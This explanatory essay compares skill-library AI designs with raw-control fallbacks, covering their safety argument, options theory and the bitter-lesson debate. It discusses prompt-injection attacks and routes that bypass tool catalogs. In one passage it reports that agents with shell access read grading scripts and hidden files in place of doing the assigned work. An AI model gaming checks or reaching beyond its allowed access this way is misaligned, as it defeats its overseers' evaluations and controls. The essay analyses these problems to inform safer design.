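# Skill-library AI designs under competitive pressure, and the addition of raw-control fallbacks

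## Skill libraries, raw control and the safety argument for separating them

A skill library is a finite set of named, ready-made behaviours, called *skills* or *primitives*, through which an AI system acts. Examples are "grasp at this pose" for a robot arm and "create a calendar event" for a software assistant. The learned part of the system, the *planner*, decides which skill to run next and with what settings, and other code carries it out. Roboticists have written such modules for decades, mostly because long tasks are easier to plan and learn when the steps are large. The design also appeals on safety grounds, because a bad decision can do only limited damage if people have checked every skill in the library and the planner has no other way to act.

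The alternative is to let the planner use *raw control*, the system's lowest-level interface. On a robot, this usually means setting the torque at each joint. On a computer, it means using a shell (the program that runs typed commands) or the mouse and keyboard. An *end-to-end policy*, a network that maps observations to low-level actions with no hand-chosen skills in between, always works at or near this level. If it builds on a pretrained vision-language model, roboticists call it a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA.

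### A kitchen robot and an office agent

A planner for a kitchen robot arm could be limited to four primitives: reach, grasp, push and release. Nasiriany, Liu and Zhu (2021) wrote these primitives for a simulated arm in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Behavior Primitives for Diverse Manipulation Tasks* and later moved them to a real one. Reach takes a target position. Grasp takes a position and an angle for the hand. Push takes a starting position, an angle and a displacement, seven numbers in all, and release takes nothing. Each primitive has a short hand-written controller that turns the call into at most twenty small movements. For work at a table, reach lifts the hand to a set height, carries it across and lowers it onto the target. A reviewer can read that code and know what path the hand will take across the table.

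The learned part of the system has two levels. One network picks the primitive, and a second fills in its parameters. This second step, called *modulation*, adjusts the primitive's target, speed or force without changing what the primitive is.

The office agent is a language model that does clerical and technical work for a company. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) built a library for such an agent in a simulated software firm. The library is a *typed tool catalog*, a set of 60 functions with fixed names and argument types. Six of them handle files in the agent's workspace, and the other 54 operate the firm's chat, file storage, code hosting and project tracker. They cover what the firm's tasks require, but not everything a shell could reach. In one variant, called *programmatic tool calling*, the model writes a Python program that can loop over the tools and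 chain them together, instead of calling them one at a time. This variant is still a skill library because the program runs in a restricted runtime without a shell and can affect the outside world only through the 60 tools.

| Term | Meaning | Kitchen robot | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Learned component that chooses the next primitive and its parameters | Network that picks among four skills | Language model |
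| Primitive (skill) | Named, pre-built behaviour that the planner can call | Push | Create an issue in the project tracker |
| Modulation | Adjusting a primitive through its parameters | Where the push starts and how far it goes | Title and text of the issue |
| Raw control | Lowest-level interface the system offers | Joint torques | Shell, or mouse and keyboard |
| Raw-control fallback (escape hatch) | Raw control beside the library, for cases the library does not handle | Torque commands when no skill fits | A shell when no tool fits |
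| Bypass | Any route by which the planner causes an effect that no reviewed primitive permits | A joint command swings the elbow into a glass | A shell command wipes a disk that no tool can touch |

Mak and colleagues ran into bypass while developing their experiments. Some agents with a shell skipped the assigned work and pulled the answers from the grading scripts in the benchmark's public repository. Others read the files behind the simulated coworkers when they should have asked the coworkers in writing. The researchers blocked the repository and encrypted the files before the runs they report. A shell is the obvious way around a catalog, but a faulty tool can also provide one. A search tool that passes its argument unchecked to the operating system, for example, may run any command hidden in that argument.

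The line between skills and raw control is partly a matter of degree. Nasiriany and colleagues recognised that four skills might not be enough for every task, so they gave the planner a fifth option, "atomic", which moves the hand by a small displacement that the planner chooses. An ordinary controller still turns that displacement into joint commands, so the planner never sets a torque. This makes little difference to a reviewer, because a long run of arbitrary small displacements can trace almost any path within the arm's reach, and nobody has checked that path beforehand. The fifth option is therefore effectively a raw-control fallback, and the kitchen robot in the running example does not have it.

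### The safety argument

Written out, the case for the design has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have reviewed each primitive, over all the parameters it accepts, and found its effects acceptable.
2. The planner can act on the world only by calling primitives.
3. So every effect the planner can have is a composition of reviewed effects.

Let *L* be the library and *X*(*a*) the set of parameters that primitive *a* accepts. A plan is a finite sequence (*a*₁, *x*₁), …, (*a*ₙ, *x*ₙ) in which every *a*ᵢ belongs to *L* and every *x*ᵢ to *X*(*a*ᵢ). Under Premise 2, the planner can produce only such sequences.

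The argument holds even if the planner is badly trained, confused, or under somebody else's influence. This is why the idea appeals to people who defend software agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees while they rely on the current class of language models, so they propose restricting what the agent can do. In their strictest design, the model only translates a request into one or more predefined actions and never sees the results. For an assistant that tidies a user's files, they compare this design with a model that has full shell access. The shell could in principle handle every request, but any file on the machine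 might contain text that leads the model to run an attacker's code. Hard-coded actions prevent this attack, but whoever writes them must do most of the work, and the assistant becomes much worse at handling loosely worded searches.

Premise 2 is a claim about engineering, and asking the model to stay inside the library does not make it true. *AnovaX* (2026) describes a voice assistant that operates the user's own computer. The model's instructions include such a request, but a separate Python function also checks every plan and rejects the whole plan if any step names a tool outside a list of eleven. The same function checks every sub-plan. *SLoSa* (2026) applies a similar rule to small language models that plan for robots. Its verifier classes any plan with an undefined action as a format error, the same as output it cannot parse.

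Computer security has a similar gatekeeper, the *reference monitor*, which comes from a 1972 report for the US Air Force and stands between programs and the resources they request. Irvine's *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* gives three requirements: every access must go through the mechanism, nobody can tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A bypass violates the first requirement. The third favours short lists and simple checks, and becomes harder to meet as a library grows to thousands of skills.

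The argument depends on Premise 1 more than it seems to, because tools take parameters. A reviewer can examine a push over its whole range of distances, but not an email tool over every text it might send. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an email assistant that fixes its list of actions before it reads any mail. An attacker's message can then no longer add an action, but it can still influence the recipient and body of an email the assistant was already going to send. *AnovaX* restricts parameters by refusing any plan that contains one of about thirty forbidden patterns, including commands that erase files and words such as "password". This is much weaker protection than the list of tools, since it stops only what its author thought of. In the extreme case, a tool named "run this code" with a free text argument would pass a check on tool names and still allow any code to run.

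### A bound on effects and a readable record

The argument offers two benefits, and a system can have either without the other.

One safety benefit of a skill library is that it limits what a robot can do. If a kitchen robot has no skill for turning on the stove, and reviewers have prevented its push skill from touching the knobs, it will not turn on the stove. People can know this before the robot runs, without looking inside the planner.

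The other is a record that people can follow. "Grasp the cup, reach to the shelf, release" makes sense to a person who has never seen the code. A log of joint torques for the same ten seconds contains thousands of numbers that would mean very little to that person. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, makes a similar point about software. With a shell, the surrounding program receives a string of text that has the same shape whether the command lists a folder or deletes it. A call to a dedicated tool has a name and typed arguments, so the program can stop it, ask the user to confirm it, or log it and replay it later. The guide recommends dedicated tools above all for actions that are hard to reverse.

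A tool's effects can be tightly limited even if its log is hard to read, and the reverse is also common. A shell inside an isolated container may be tightly limited by the container, yet leave a record that takes an expert to read. The email tool leaves a clear log entry, "send email", but there is only a loose limit on what the email can bring about.

### Harmless skills in harmful sequences

Neither benefit guarantees that the system will do no harm. The conclusion is about compositions of reviewed effects, and acceptable effects can combine into an unacceptable one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of two everyday commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Each is innocuous alone, but together they can find a user's confidential documents and put them on a public network drive.

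Reviewers assess a skill in advance, but its effect depends on the state in which it starts. For example, switching on a microwave to warm a slice of potato is harmless unless there is a metal spoon inside. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev et al., 2026) tests whether planners can handle this problem in household tasks. They choose from a fixed list of actions in scenes with about twelve potential hazards each, and every task has at least one safe solution. One model, Qwen3-32B, judged single actions correctly 92.6% of the time, but only about half of the full plans it wrote were free of hazards, even with safety guidelines and worked examples in the prompt. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 78% of the tasks safely. Stronger models have since appeared and may well do better, but that improvement would come from the planner's judgement, which the safety argument was not supposed to rely on.

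The order of actions also matters. *SafeMind* (2025) uses rules such as putting the fruit into the blender before turning it on, or pouring the oil no more than two steps after lighting the stove. Checking "turn on" or "put in" on its own would not reveal a violation.

A stronger review would close the gap. If reviewers could show that every permitted call, from any safe state, keeps the world in a safe state until it finishes, then by induction no sequence of calls could leave the safe states, whatever its length. Ordinary review shows only that a skill does what its name suggests under the conditions the reviewers had in mind. Reviewers also can't check every plan in advance. *AnovaX* has only eleven tools and allows at most eight steps in a plan, but that already gives 11⁸, or about 214 million, different eight-step sequences, without counting the choice of parameters. The remaining options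 are to add rules about sequences on top of the library, or to check each plan as it is proposed.

### Who holds the raw control

Many products offer both a library and a low-level interface. Whether a product has given up the restriction depends on who can use that interface.

Customers normally direct Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, through high-level commands. The company's *Joint Control API (Beta)* describes a lower-level interface that lets customers with a special licence send each joint a desired position, velocity and load. If they set the two feedback gains and the position and velocity commands to zero, they control torque alone, though the robot still clips their commands to its own limits. This access is for developers and customers, and does not extend to a planner on the same robot that can call only skills.

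The desktop version of Claude, by contrast, gives raw control to the planner itself. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) announced that the model would first use connectors, which are ready-made links to services such as Slack or Google Calendar, and would operate the browser, mouse, keyboard and screen directly where no connector exists. Once the user enables the feature, the planner makes this switch in the middle of a task. Only this second kind of access, which the planner has while it runs, is a raw-control fallback in the sense that threatens premise 2.

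Raw control licensed to a person can pass to a learned component without any change to the product. Boston Dynamics suggests streaming joint commands 100 to 333 times a second for uses that include running trained machine-learning policies. A customer who connects such a policy to the stream gives it the access that the licence gave to a person. A torque interface in a manual is therefore weak evidence about what the planner can do, and a reader also has to know what is sending the commands.

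Even a sound safety argument is of little use if nobody keeps to the design. Whether a restricted system can compete with systems that act directly depends largely on two factors. One is *coverage*, the share of wanted tasks that a planner can complete using only the library. The other is whether the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods tend to overtake hand-built structure as computing power grows, applies to skills. Developers who start with a library may also later add fallbacks that undo the restriction. They could instead meet new demands with a *self-extending library*, to which the agent adds its own skills, although premise 1 then requires somebody to review the additions. They can also rely on *lower-level limits*, restrictions beneath the planner's interface that apply whatever the planner commands. Mak and colleagues recommend a fixed catalog where security or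 compliance rules demand one, and a shell where the operator can isolate it. Anthropic's guide gives reasons for dedicated tools but also tells developers to keep asking, as models improve, which of these boundaries they can remove.

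## What theory says a fixed set of skills costs

A planner that can only call skills can at best match one that controls every step, and it can do much worse. Researchers have studied this loss most closely in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect reward. The usual framework comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which calls a skill an *option*.

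### Options and planning over them

The framework starts from a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. What happens next depends only on the current state and action. A reward that arrives *k* steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and *V*(*s*) is the expected total discounted reward from state *s* under the best possible policy.

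An option has three parts:

- an *initiation set*, the states in which the agent may start it;
- a *policy*, which chooses the actions while the option runs;
- a *termination condition*, the probability in each state that the option ends there.

The initiation set of a door-opening option contains the states where a door is present. The policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the door is open. A single action also counts as an option that always ends after one step. Sutton and colleagues call these single actions "primitive", but roboticists use that word for whole skills, so "one-step action" is less ambiguous. A skill with parameters is a family of options, one for each setting.

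Once an option starts, the planner makes no decision until it ends. Sutton and colleagues prove that an MDP with any fixed set of options, each run to its end, is a *semi-Markov decision process*, which is an MDP whose actions take varying amounts of time. Standard planning methods therefore still work. For each option *o* the planner needs two forecasts: *r*(*s*, *o*), the discounted reward the option will collect, and *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *o*), the probability that it will end in state *s*′, discounted for the time it takes. The best value attainable with a library *L* then satisfies

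*V*ₗ(*s*) = max over *o* in *L* of [ *r*(*s*, *o*) + Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *o*) *V*ₗ(*s*′) ],

where the sum runs over all end states *s*′ and the maximum covers only options that can start in *s*.

### The loss and the standard remedy

For every state, *V*ₗ(*s*) ≤ *V*(*s*), because running options is one way of choosing one-step actions, and no way of choosing them does better than the best policy. If *L* contains every one-step action, the two values are equal, since the planner can copy the best policy step by step.

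The theory's remedy for a library that loses value is therefore a raw-control fallback, which works for every task without anyone having to know the task in advance. The "atomic" movement that Nasiriany and colleagues gave their robot arm is a practical version of this fallback.

Sutton and colleagues show the problem in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each room has two options, one for reaching each of its two exits. These are enough when the goal is in a hallway. When the goal is in the middle of a room, planning with the hallway options alone can never fully solve the task, because they only end in hallways. Adding the four one-step moves to the options makes the task solvable. In a learning experiment, an agent with only the hallway options sometimes reached the mid-room goal by accident, because a third of all moves went in a random wrong direction. It performed worse in the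 long run than agents that had the one-step moves.

Adding one-step actions is enough to remove the loss, but it isn't always necessary. If there is only one task and its best policy is already known, a library can store that whole policy as a single option and lose nothing. Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) had to exclude this trivial answer in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* to make their question about good options meaningful. The loss comes from tasks for which the library has no suitable skill, so a library of two skills that is perfect for one task can be useless for the next.

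### A corridor with a forbidden cell

A robot starts at cell 0 of a corridor with eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. It earns a reward of 1 if it stops at cell 7, multiplied by 0.9 for every cell it moves. It may cross cell 8 but must not stop there, because it would block a fire door.

Suppose the library has two skills, "go to 5" and "go to 10". Every call ends at cell 5 or cell 10, so no sequence of calls can stop at cell 7, and the value is 0. A robot with full control would roll seven cells and stop, which is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

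Several changes can each recover the full 0.48. With one-step moves, the robot goes to 5 and takes two more steps. If the planner can interrupt a skill at any cell, it calls "go to 10" and stops at 7. If a single skill "go to *x*" replaces the original two, the planner sets *x* to 7. The robot crosses the same seven cells each time, but not all of these changes prevent it from stopping at cell 8.

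| What the planner may use | Best value from cell 0 | Can the robot stop at cell 8? |
|---|---|---|
| "Go to 5" and "go to 10" | 0 | No |
| The same two, plus one-step moves | 0.48 | Yes, by taking a third step from cell 5 |
| The same two, with free interruption | 0.48 | Yes, by breaking off one cell later |
| "Go to *x*", for any *x* | 0.48 | Yes, in one call |
| "Go to *x*", for *x* on an approved list with 7 but without 8 | 0.48 | No |

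Only the approved list recovers the value and still rules out cell 8. A penalty for stopping there would give a good planner a reason to avoid the cell, but the safety argument for skill libraries is supposed to hold for a bad planner too. Engineers could instead make the motor controller refuse any stop at cell 8. That would work with one-step moves or interruption, but only because it removes part of the raw control.

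The list also requires somebody to know which cells matter. If it contains 5, 7 and 10, a new task that rewards stopping at cell 6 yields no reward until somebody adds 6. A list of every cell except 8 loses value only on tasks that reward stopping at cell 8, a loss the reviewers intended. Such a list is easy to write for eleven cells but much harder to write for a kitchen or a company's computer systems.

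### Interrupting a skill

Sutton and colleagues present interruption as an improvement that takes almost no extra work. Suppose a planner already has a policy for choosing among options and knows what each choice is worth. Let *Q*(*s*, *o*) be the value of continuing with option *o* from state *s*, and *W*(*s*) the value of choosing again under the same policy. The planner now drops *o* whenever *Q*(*s*, *o*) < *W*(*s*). By their interruption theorem, the new behaviour is worth at least as much as the old from every state, and strictly more from any state where an interruption has some chance of following. The proof compares the two behaviours at the point of interruption, where the planner replaces a continuation with one of higher value, then applies the same comparison to everything that follows.

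Their example is a journey across a flat area with seven landmarks. Each option heads straight for one landmark and can start only within a certain distance of it. The best route from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. If the agent can interrupt an option partway, it cuts the corners and needs 474. The best route with unrestricted movement takes 425, so interruption removes 126 of the 175 steps that the library added.

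The theorem does not guarantee that its rule recovers all of the loss, and in the corridor the rule recovers none. With "go to 5" and "go to 10", continuing a skill and choosing a new one are both always worth 0, so the planner never interrupts a skill at cell 7. Free interruption reaches 0.48 only because the planner can also consider stopping points that are not in the library.

Interruption can also invalidate a safety review. Suppose reviewers let the kitchen robot carry a cup only to the shelf or the counter and release it there. If the planner can interrupt the carrying skill halfway and call "release", the cup falls on the floor. Reviewers who checked only the end of each skill would miss this. They would catch it under the stronger standard, which requires every skill to keep the world safe from any safe starting state, because "release" is unsafe in mid-air.

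### Skills trained without regard to what follows

So far the skills have been fixed and only the choice among them has varied. When the system also learns how to carry out each skill, value can disappear in another way. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, studied a method, MAXQ, in which a programmer divides a task into subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each. He distinguished two standards for the result:

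- A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the most reward of all policies that fit the programmer's division.
- It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

His example is a robot that starts in the left of two rooms and must reach a goal in the right one, with a penalty of 1 per move. Two doors connect the rooms. The subtask "exit" ends at either door and scores them equally, so the robot learns to take the nearer one. But the goal is two moves away after the upper door and six after the lower, so from some cells the robot would do better to walk further to the upper door. The learned policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal.

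A library of separately trained skills has the same weakness. A grasping skill trained only to get hold of a mug quickly may grip it by the rim, which is fine for putting the mug on a shelf but awkward for filling it.

Changing the subtask's scores can repair this loss without adding raw control. In the maze, the programmer could score the two doors at −2 and −6, and the robot would then learn the best route overall. If the right scores are hard to guess, Dietterich suggests making a few copies of the subtask with different scores and letting the agent learn which one to call. The copies give the planner more skills to choose from but no new way to act outside them.

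Dietterich accepted the weaker standard, recursive optimality, because it lets the agent learn a subtask without considering its context and then reuse it elsewhere. Reviewers want skills that make sense on their own for a similar reason. But a subtask is easy to define badly. Dietterich describes a version of the maze in which the robot can also move west and the right-hand subtask ends either at the goal or when the robot leaves the room. From most cells, leaving is the quickest way to finish the subtask, so the robot goes back and forth between the rooms forever.

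### How large the loss can be

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives conditions under which a library loses little. He divides the states of a finite MDP into regions. Each option can start anywhere in one region and ends as soon as the agent leaves it. Suppose every region has at least one option that is nearly right from every state in it: running that option and then acting optimally earns at most ε less than acting optimally from the start. Then the best policy that uses only the library satisfies

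*V*(*s*) − *V*ₗ(*s*) ≤ ε / (1 − γ) for every state *s*.

The bound adds up the value lost over successive choices. The first option loses at most ε. The second also loses at most ε, but at least one step later, so discounting reduces its loss to at most γε. The total loss is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ). Small losses can therefore add up to as much as 10ε when γ is 0.9, and 100ε when γ is 0.99.

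The bound relies on the demanding assumption that every region already has a nearly right skill. In the corridor, suppose cells 5 to 9 form a region whose only skill is "go to 10". Stopping at once in cell 7 is worth 1. Going on to 10 and then acting optimally means three cells out and three back, which is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. So ε is at least 0.47, and the bound allows a loss of 4.7 or more, although the largest possible loss is 1. The bound is therefore no useful guarantee when a skill is missing. It is also hard to apply in practice, because ε measures the distance from optimal behaviour, which developers usually do not know when they choose a library.

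Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, remove the requirement that the world have finitely many states, which is useful for robots because joint angles vary continuously. Their planner works in a simplified model with a finite number *n* of regions and its own discount factor γ′, which is no larger than γ. They assume that each action in the model has a matching option in the real system. From every point of entry to a region, this option must collect nearly the predicted reward, with an error of at most α, and leave for the predicted regions at nearly the predicted discounted rate, with an error of at most β. The model must also never underestimate what the options can do. The resulting behaviour then falls short of the optimum by at most

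[α(1 − γ′) + β*n*] / [(1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)].

This guarantee can be weak when tasks are long. If rewards are at most 1 per step and both discount factors are 0.99, the total value is at most 100. With ten regions, even a β of one in a million then allows a loss of 10. Actual losses may be far smaller, since the formula covers the worst case.

The choice of where skills begin and end also affects the loss. In *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur (2021) train skills that move a robot between regions that a person chooses. Their bound on how far the result can fall short of the true optimum assumes that actions have predictable results, that the only reward comes at the goal, and that every route to the goal passes through a connected series of the chosen regions. It also assumes that each skill works about equally well from every point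 in its starting region.

The researchers tested regions of different sizes and positions in simulated mazes of 9 and 16 rooms. Small regions at the doorways gave the highest reward. With regions of the same size at the room centres, the robot learned quickly but ended up with a lower reward, probably because it could no longer cut diagonally across a room. Regions that filled whole rooms did badly. They concluded that small regions were crucial and that placing them at bottlenecks mattered less.

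### What good skills save

A restricted planner may still do better in practice, because *V*(*s*) assumes perfect planning, and real agents have limited time and data. In the four rooms, Sutton and colleagues used value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly updates each cell's estimated value using the estimates for the cells the agent can reach next. With one-step moves, accurate estimates spread from the goal by one cell per round. With hallway options and a goal in a hallway, they spread by one room per round, and the planner had a complete optimal policy after two rounds.

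Options can also help an agent find rewards it does not yet know about. Abel reports on *covering options*, which link states that are far apart. In a version of the four rooms, an agent that chooses at random needs an expected 1,094.8 decisions to visit every cell without covering options and 672.0 with them. In an open nine-by-nine grid, they cut the number from 460.5 to 258.6.

Faster exploration did not always mean better learning. When the agents received the options before training, covering options made little difference in either grid, helped greatly in a driving game, and hurt performance in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. When agents built the options during training, those with covering options learned to reach the goal of a large maze in some episodes, while an agent with only one-step actions never found it.

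Covering options supplement one-step actions, so these results support a library with a fallback more directly than a library alone. However, Abel points out that keeping both gives the agent more choices at every decision and makes it search the full space of policies again, which can slow learning, so he thinks it is often sensible to keep only the options. This argument against raw control is unrelated to safety. Dietterich notes that adding one-step actions guarantees the optimum in the end, but makes it hard to prove anything about how much the options speed up learning, and the options may even slow it.

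Finding the best options is computationally hard. Jinnai and colleagues studied how to find the smallest set of options that, when added to the one-step actions, lets value iteration finish within a given number of rounds. They considered only options with one starting state and one end state. This problem is NP-hard even when each action in a given state has only one possible result, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

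Their proof uses *set cover*, the problem of choosing the fewest groups that together contain every item. They turn each item into a starting state and each group into a state on the way to the goal. An option from a group's state straight to the goal speeds up planning from every starting state in that group, so choosing the fewest options is the same as choosing the fewest groups. Good approximations are also hard to find, and their approximation algorithms take more computation than solving the original task.

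This result concerns worst cases and planning speed, so people can still write a good library for a kitchen. But a system that learns additions to its own library cannot rely on an efficient general method for finding the best ones.

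## The bitter lesson and the argument from competition

The best-known reason to expect skill libraries to lose comes from Sutton, who helped invent options. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem by a large margin. He attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, which makes adding knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But over slightly longer than a typical project, computing power grows enormously, and methods that can use it pull ahead.

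Sutton rests this on four cases:

- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods that used human understanding of the game.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about 20 years later, with search and with learning from games the program played against itself.
- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep learning later went further with even less such knowledge.
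- **Computer vision.** Early programs searched for edges and simple solid shapes. Neural networks replaced them and kept only a few built-in assumptions about images.

In each case, he writes, built-in knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a larger scale. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) separates two readings of the essay. The "soft" reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation, and the "hard" reading is that scale is all anyone needs. The soft reading summarizes past results, so a forecast about skill libraries has to rest on something closer to the hard reading.

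### From the lesson to skill libraries

Sutton does not discuss skill libraries in the essay. An argument against them can be built from it in four premises:

1. A skill library encodes people's ideas about how tasks divide into steps.
2. General methods, which learn that division or do without it, gain more from added computation.
3. Computation keeps growing, so general methods eventually overtake.
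4. Buyers choose the more capable product.

It would follow that products restricted to a skill library lose.

The theory of options makes the middle of this argument more precise. A planner limited to library *L* can do no better than *V*ₗ(*s*), while a planner with raw control can keep improving towards *V*(*s*). The library planner may well do better at first, but if *V*ₗ(*s*) is lower than *V*(*s*), a good enough planner with raw control will overtake it. If the two values are equal or nearly equal, raw control may offer no worthwhile gain. Developers can also raise *V*ₗ(*s*) by adding skills.

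The first premise fits some libraries better than others. The kitchen arm's "reach" skill encodes an engineer's ideas about how to move a hand across a table. "Create a calendar event" encodes much less of an engineer's thinking, since the calendar service already offers that operation. Developers can also train a neural network to carry out each skill, so that people choose only where skills begin and end. Sutton wanted agents that can discover things as people do, and a library of skills that the agent discovered would not obviously conflict with his lesson.

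### Brooks and the total cost

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week after the essay appeared, arguing in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People designed convolutional networks, then the standard kind for images, to recognise an object anywhere in the picture. Learning this from examples would have taken many times as much training. People also chose the network's structure, assembled the training data and wrote the labels.

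Brooks also had doubts about the hardware. Some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for a chip's computing power was lengthening from one year to twenty. Self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 for a human brain, and many small robots could not supply that much power. He concluded that researchers should compare the total cost of each solution, including human work and energy.

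Later developments have weakened parts of this reply. Sutton had already allowed for convolution in his essay, and vision transformers, which drop it, have since matched or beaten convolutional networks when given enough training data. Progress on single chips slowed, but developers trained on far more of them. The point about total cost still matters for skill libraries. A four-skill library takes an engineer's time, while an end-to-end policy requires demonstrations, training and more computing power on the robot. The library may be cheaper for years if the robot does a few fixed jobs. With thousands of jobs, the cost of training is spread over all of them, but an engineer has to write and test each skill the library lacks.

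### Knowledge and limits

A skill library gives the planner ready-made ways to act and prevents it from acting in any other way. Sutton's evidence concerns the first function. In his four cases, researchers added knowledge to make programs play games or recognise speech and images better, and the knowledge eventually stopped helping. Designers don't add safety limits to improve performance, so better performance without a limit does not show that the limit has failed.

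Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997, could make only legal moves, and this did not weaken its search. A system can therefore restrict its actions and still use methods that scale. But Kasparov had to follow the same rules. A company that restricts its own product may have competitors that don't restrict theirs, and it can lose sales to them even if the restriction doesn't encode any assumptions about how to do the job.

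The more closely a limit fits the danger, the less it hurts performance. The first commenter under Brooks's post suggested that built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions and leave the right ones alone, but admitted that it is not at all obvious how to do this. In the corridor, the list of every cell except 8 does this perfectly. Allowing only "go to 5" and "go to 10" also keeps the robot out of cell 8, but it rules out eight harmless stopping places too, and the bitter lesson applies to those unnecessary restrictions. They hold back a better planner more, because it could have made good use of those places.

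### Where data are scarce

Computation helps a learning method only if the method has data to learn from. A Go program can produce its own data by playing itself, since the rules fully determine what each move does. Software agents can learn in a fairly similar way. A developer can copy a container, let the agent try a task, check the result automatically and start again. Developers already train models on shell use this way. A robot, however, has to wait for real objects to move, and it can break them.

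In a 2026 debate among computer-vision researchers, Sitzmann's *The Bitter Lesson of Computer Vision* extended Sutton's argument from algorithms to the intermediate products of vision software, such as object labels and 3D reconstructions. Sitzmann considers these products a compromise from a time when models could not learn the whole path from images to actions, and he expects robots to stop using 3D representations. In manufacturing, he thinks developers will adapt models to existing printer interfaces and file formats in the near term. In the very long run, he finds it plausible that people will give AI direct control of the machine's actuators (the motors and other parts that move it), which would be raw control in the strict sense.

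Sitzmann is much less confident about how to get there. He thinks the core problem is the lack of paired data on perception and action. Large robot fleets are expensive, and people currently collect most of the useful data by steering robots remotely. Driving is an exception because people already drive cars. He also rules out letting many robots explore essentially at random, since they could hurt themselves and others. Video models might supply some of the missing knowledge, but he knew of no clear demonstration that developers could easily turn one into a robot policy. Woods (2026), in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, quotes him as saying that "pixels don't control a robot." His group has tried generating a video of a hand picking up a mug and having a robot copy the hand's path, which he describes as a first step.

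*The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), from a vision laboratory at Brown University, accepts much of the bitter lesson but disputes what counts as hand-crafted. It argues that three-dimensional shape is a physical quantity, so a 3D reconstruction is a measurement, much like a CT scan. Models may also need less data to learn from 3D shape than from video. Some 3D generation models needed fewer than a million examples, while a robot world model called DreamDojo used 44,000 hours of video. These counts are hard to compare because the models do different jobs and 3D objects and hours of video are different units. The paper itself treats the advantage as an observation that still needs measuring. It also compares the best robot hands to a dog's jaw, and doubts that ordinary video carries enough information about contact to teach fine handling.

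Neither side of this exchange defends hand-written skills. The critics want better data for learning, which would eventually help end-to-end policies too. Scarce data therefore prolongs the advantage of robot skill libraries, but it isn't evidence that the advantage will last. Software skill libraries will probably lose theirs sooner.

### Tools, agents and bounded services

An economic version of the argument is older than Sutton's essay. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares "tool" AIs, which only give answers for people to act on, with "agent" AIs, which act for themselves. Gwern expects agents to win, partly because people want results more than advice. A driver, for example, would like to get to the destination without driving.

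Human overseers also slow a system down. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, the rule that the time taken by other steps limits the gain from speeding up one step. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed. He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations learns more from them.

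A planner with a skill library is already an agent in Gwern's sense, since nobody has to approve each step. A program can check a call against a list much faster than a person can read it, so a library avoids most of the delay of human review. Amdahl's law still applies where the library has gaps. Suppose an office agent finishes a task in one minute but hands the 10% of tasks it cannot do to a person, who needs 30 minutes for each. The average is 3.9 minutes per task, and the person accounts for 3 of them. An infinitely fast agent would save only 0.9 minutes, while a rival with a shell that handled the remaining tasks in a minute each would average 1 minute.

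Gwern's other main argument is that an agent can always choose to only give answers, so it can match any tool AI and sometimes beat it. The argument applies directly to skill libraries, because a system with raw control can likewise match one limited to a skill library and sometimes beat it. Gwern notes that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The comparison also covers only the agent's best achievable performance, not the damage it might do when it fails. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the competitive pressure to adopt them will remain.

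Drexler (2019) takes the opposing view in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded resources. One of these services develops new services, so the collection can become as general as any single agent. Drexler argues that broad abilities are best built by combining focused ones, and that a general-purpose agent offers no compelling extra value. He thinks competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. He acknowledges ample risks, including that these services could make it easier to build a dangerous agent.

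Drexler's position supports a fixed library less than it might seem to. He does not object to training a service end to end, so each service can be as opaque inside as any other network. The collection stays competitive because it keeps growing, which makes it a self-extending library.

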